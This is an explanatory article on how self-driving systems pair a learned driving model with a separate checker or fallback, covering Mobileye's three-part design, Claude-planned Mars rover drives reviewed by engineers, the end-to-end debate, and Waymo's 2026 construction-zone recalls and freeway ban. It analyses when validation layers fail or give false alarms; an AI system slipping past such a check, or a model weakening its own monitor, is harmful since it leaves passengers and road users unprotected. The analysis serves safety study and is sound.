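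Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety assessment program, named the CLA its best performer of 2025 out of 49 models. The score combines crash protection with tests of features such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. This is good evidence that the CLA is safe, but Euro NCAP did not test whether one stack catches the other's mistakes. A person also supervises the CLA's system, because it is driver assistance.

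Mercedes-Benz wants to remove that supervision. NVIDIA describes the same pairing in the new S-Class as ready for Level 4, where a car drives itself without a person standing by. In October 2026, Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that Mercedes-Benz was extending its work with Alpamayo toward Levels 3 and 4. None of the European projects he covered was yet a full commercial service.

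### Mobileye's second driver

Mobileye divides the work among three parts. The Primary is a complete self-driving system that proposes a trajectory. The Guardian only checks whether that trajectory is safe and feasible. The Fallback is another complete self-driving system that provides its own trajectory in case the Guardian finds a problem.

| Primary's plan | Guardian's decision | Fallback's plan | The car's path |
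|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Accepts | Either | Safe |
| Safe | Wrongly rejects | Safe | Safe |
| Safe | Wrongly rejects | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Rejects | Safe | Safe |
| Unsafe | Rejects | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Wrongly accepts | Either | Unsafe |

At least two parts must be wrong before the car follows an unsafe path. If each were wrong once in 1,000 decisions, independently of the others, the car would follow an unsafe path about three times in a million.

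The second row shows the main advantage over a fallback that only brakes. When the Guardian wrongly rejects a plan, the car can keep driving, so a false alarm does little harm. But Mobileye has to build and verify a second self-driving system, which is far more work than verifying a braking rule. The three parts may also make the same mistake, such as mistaking a queue for a delivery.

Mobileye uses fixed rules to address planning errors, such as misinterpreting another driver's intentions, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. The rules, called RSS, are distance formulas that Shashua helped propose in 2017.

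Mobileye is also adding a slower layer. Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that Shashua wants a level of understanding above the software that computes trajectories in real time, because he considers driving "a decision-making problem in a social environment." A "Fast Think" layer that runs dozens of times a second handles steering and braking, according to Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Mobileye thus separates slow reasoning from fast control much as Waymo does.

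### A rover with hours to spare

The strictest separation so far was on Mars. On December 8 and 10, 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 m and 246 m along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude models. Claude had no part in the driving once the rover started to move. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* and NASA's account together give these steps:

1. Claude analyzed images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground to find hazards such as boulders and sand ripples.
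2. It joined ten-meter segments into a route, criticized and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.
3. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.
4. Rover drivers reviewed the route and made minor changes.
5. The rover followed the waypoints, with its onboard AutoNav system available to steer around obstacles between them.

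One of those changes concerned a narrow corridor between sand ripples. The drivers had photographs taken from the ground, which Claude had not received. These showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. They could improve the plan because they had a different source of information, which is also the reason for giving a car's checker its own sensors.

A car can't copy most of this procedure. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so engineers have always planned drives in advance, and the rover can stand still while they check a plan. The car in the truck example has 1.5 seconds. A closer equivalent would be a robotaxi company that uses a language model overnight to plan routes around roadworks and has staff review the routes before morning.

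The two drives are also weak evidence of how reliable Claude's routes are. Even if the drives were independent, two successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. JPL's engineers expect the method to halve the time they spend on route planning, which is a benefit whether or not the routes are safer than their own.

### The case for end-to-end control

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Three objections to hand-built boundaries support this approach, and Waymo accepts part of each.

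Hand-written rules are brittle. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) list yielding to emergency vehicles, obeying an officer's gestures and stopping for school buses as rules that are intuitive for people but hard for engineers to encode. Waymo prefers to let data, "rather than brittle human priors," determine what matters in a scene. It has replaced many specialized models with a few large ones because the collection became impossible to maintain.

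But some of these rules are easy to state, even though it is hard to recognize when they apply. A car must wait beside a school bus until the bus turns off its flashing lights and retracts its stop arm. Waymo's robotaxis sometimes stopped for a bus and then started moving again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). If the perception system detects the lights correctly, one line of code can keep the car stopped. An officer's gesture is harder to write a rule for because its meaning depends on the whole scene.

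For rules that people can state only in words, Cheng and colleagues propose a learned checker. They ask a vision-language model to judge a sample of scenes, then train a small classifier to reproduce those judgments fast enough for use while driving. The classifier will probably also learn any mistake the vision-language model makes consistently.

Boundaries also discard information. A perception system might reduce the truck to "stationary, 60 m, 2.5 m wide" and omit the brake lights of the vehicles ahead of it, which are the best clue that it is in a queue. An end-to-end network can learn to use such clues without anyone naming them in advance. It also avoids the errors that build up as each module passes its results to the next. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (2026) discusses this weakness of modular systems, along with the lack of transparency in end-to-end ones.

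This argument is strong against a narrow interface inside the driving model but weak against a checker after it. Waymo's components exchange embeddings, and Waymo can train them together from the sensors to the final trajectory, so the planner can learn to use the brake lights. Only the checker needs an explicit description, which must include where the truck is but not why it stopped.

The remaining objection is that checkers intervene wrongly. The strictest checks in *SanDRA* made the simulated car brake hard about a quarter of the time, and the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian was performing a safety function. As the driving model improves, the checker has fewer mistakes to catch but still raises false alarms.

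An invented example shows roughly when a checker would start to do more harm than good. In it, 1 in 100,000 needless hard stops causes a rear-end crash with injuries, as before, and the checker prevents nearly all the crashes the model would otherwise cause.

| Needless hard stops | Crashes they cause | The checker helps if the model alone would crash more often than |
|---|---|---|
| One per hour | 1 per 100,000 hours | Once in 5.4 million km |
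| One per 100 hours | 1 per 10 million hours | Once in 540 million km |
| One per 10,000 hours | 1 per billion hours | Once in 54 billion km |

An imprecise checker could do more harm than good once the model is very good, but a precise one would stay useful for much longer. This is a reason to improve the checker's perception before considering whether to remove it. Removing it would be reckless with NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Edge, which averaged only about 15 km between at-fault accidents or road departures in simulation, assuming an average speed of 15 m/s.

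Waymo replies that even rare errors matter at its scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car can't "hit refresh" after a mistake. At half a million trips a week, an error that occurs once in a million trips happens about every two weeks. Thirumalai also said that purely end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety bar. Neither the interview nor Waymo's post includes test results to support that claim, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favor a company with its long head start.

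Waymo and its rivals may disagree less than the labels suggest. Waymo's driving model is learned and can be trained as a whole, so its design differs from a purely end-to-end one mainly in having an explicit list of objects and a validation layer. A company could find out whether the validation layer is worth having by running the same scenes with and without it.

### What Waymo's crash record can show

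Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). That is enough driving to provide strong evidence that the whole system injures fewer people than human drivers would on the roads where Waymo operates.

The figure can't show how much the validation layer contributes, because every car in the comparison has the same layered design. Suppose Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. The table gives the number of crashes Waymo's cars would have had without the layer, for different levels of effectiveness.

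| Share of injury crashes the layer prevents | Crashes without it | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 82% fewer |
| Half | 36 | 64% fewer |
| 90% | 180 | 80% more |

Waymo's safety record doesn't show how much the layer contributes, because it also reflects lidar and radar, detailed maps, remote staff and Waymo's choice of where to drive. The record is consistent with the layer doing nothing, but also with the cars being more dangerous than human drivers without it. To isolate the layer's effect, Waymo could simulate what would have happened if the car had followed each plan the layer rejected on the road.

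Crash figures also leave out dangerous mistakes that don't end in a crash. For example, a robotaxi that drives past construction workers and hits nobody does not change the 82% figure.

### Into the construction zones

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets but continued rides on city streets.

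| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events, cars in Phoenix pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| June 16 | Waymo starts to install new software |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| November 5 | Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
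| November 6 | A car tries to pass patrol cars that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| November 11 | The DMV restricts Waymo's permits |

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal regulator, NHTSA, describes the spring events. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the November incidents. Citing later recall documents, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None led to a collision or injury, but with only 11 incidents, the chance of a collision in each could still be as high as 24%.

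A check based on physics alone would probably have accepted the paths between the cones. At 15 m/s, a car that moves 3.5 m sideways in three seconds needs a gap of about 18 m to cross a line of cones without touching one. If the cones stand 30 m apart, the car can follow the path, the area it sweeps is clear, and no vehicle is too close ahead. The check could still make the car brake for a worker or parked machine that its sensors detect, so it might prevent a collision inside the zone but not the entry itself.

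Whether a traffic-rule check would have helped depends on the error. Waymo said in its filing that in the May events the software failed to recognize the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

If the car doesn't recognize the zone, a rule against entering closed lanes won't stop it. A checker could catch this error only with other information, such as the road authority's list of planned closures. If the car recognizes the zone but ranks another hazard higher, an absolute rule would reject a path into the closed lane. But such a rule would also stop the car from using a closed lane to avoid a crash, so engineers would have to rank it against other rules, and that ranking could also be wrong.

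Waymo's validation layer is supposed to monitor every trajectory and check it against traffic laws as well as physics. It evidently did not keep the cars out of the closed lanes, and the filing doesn't mention the layer or explain why.

The June software was meant to address both explanations. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The November entries happened despite these changes. At the end of that month, Waymo was still working on a remedy and had not disclosed the cause, so it is unclear whether the same errors were involved as in May.

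The Waymo car on Interstate 280 had to interpret what other people were doing. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them, and Rivers writes that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. A physics check would treat the patrol cars as slow vehicles with free space beside them. A rule against overtaking on the shoulder could have rejected this path, but not a similar one through an empty lane.

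Waymo filed a second recall in November because its cars did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had corrected the problem before filing. In August, Waymo had used hand signals as an example of a scene in which a VLM's hints help. The recall shows that having a VLM on board did not guarantee the right response, but it does not show whether the VLM misinterpreted the signals or the rest of the system made the mistake.

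A simple rule in code that rejects any path through detected floodwater might have caught another of Waymo's errors. On faster roads, its cars could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, so even with this rule, the car would need a safe place to stop.

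The fleet's mistakes are also correlated. Seven cars entered closed lanes on the same day in May, and three entered the same closure in November. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the error until someone intervenes. A validation layer that runs the same software in every car can also repeat its errors across the fleet.

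Before the cars return to California's freeways, the DMV requires evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. By the rule of three, showing that a car wrongly enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures would take about 3,000 closures without a wrong entry. The closures would have to be different, because a hundred cars passing the same row of cones provide little more evidence than one.
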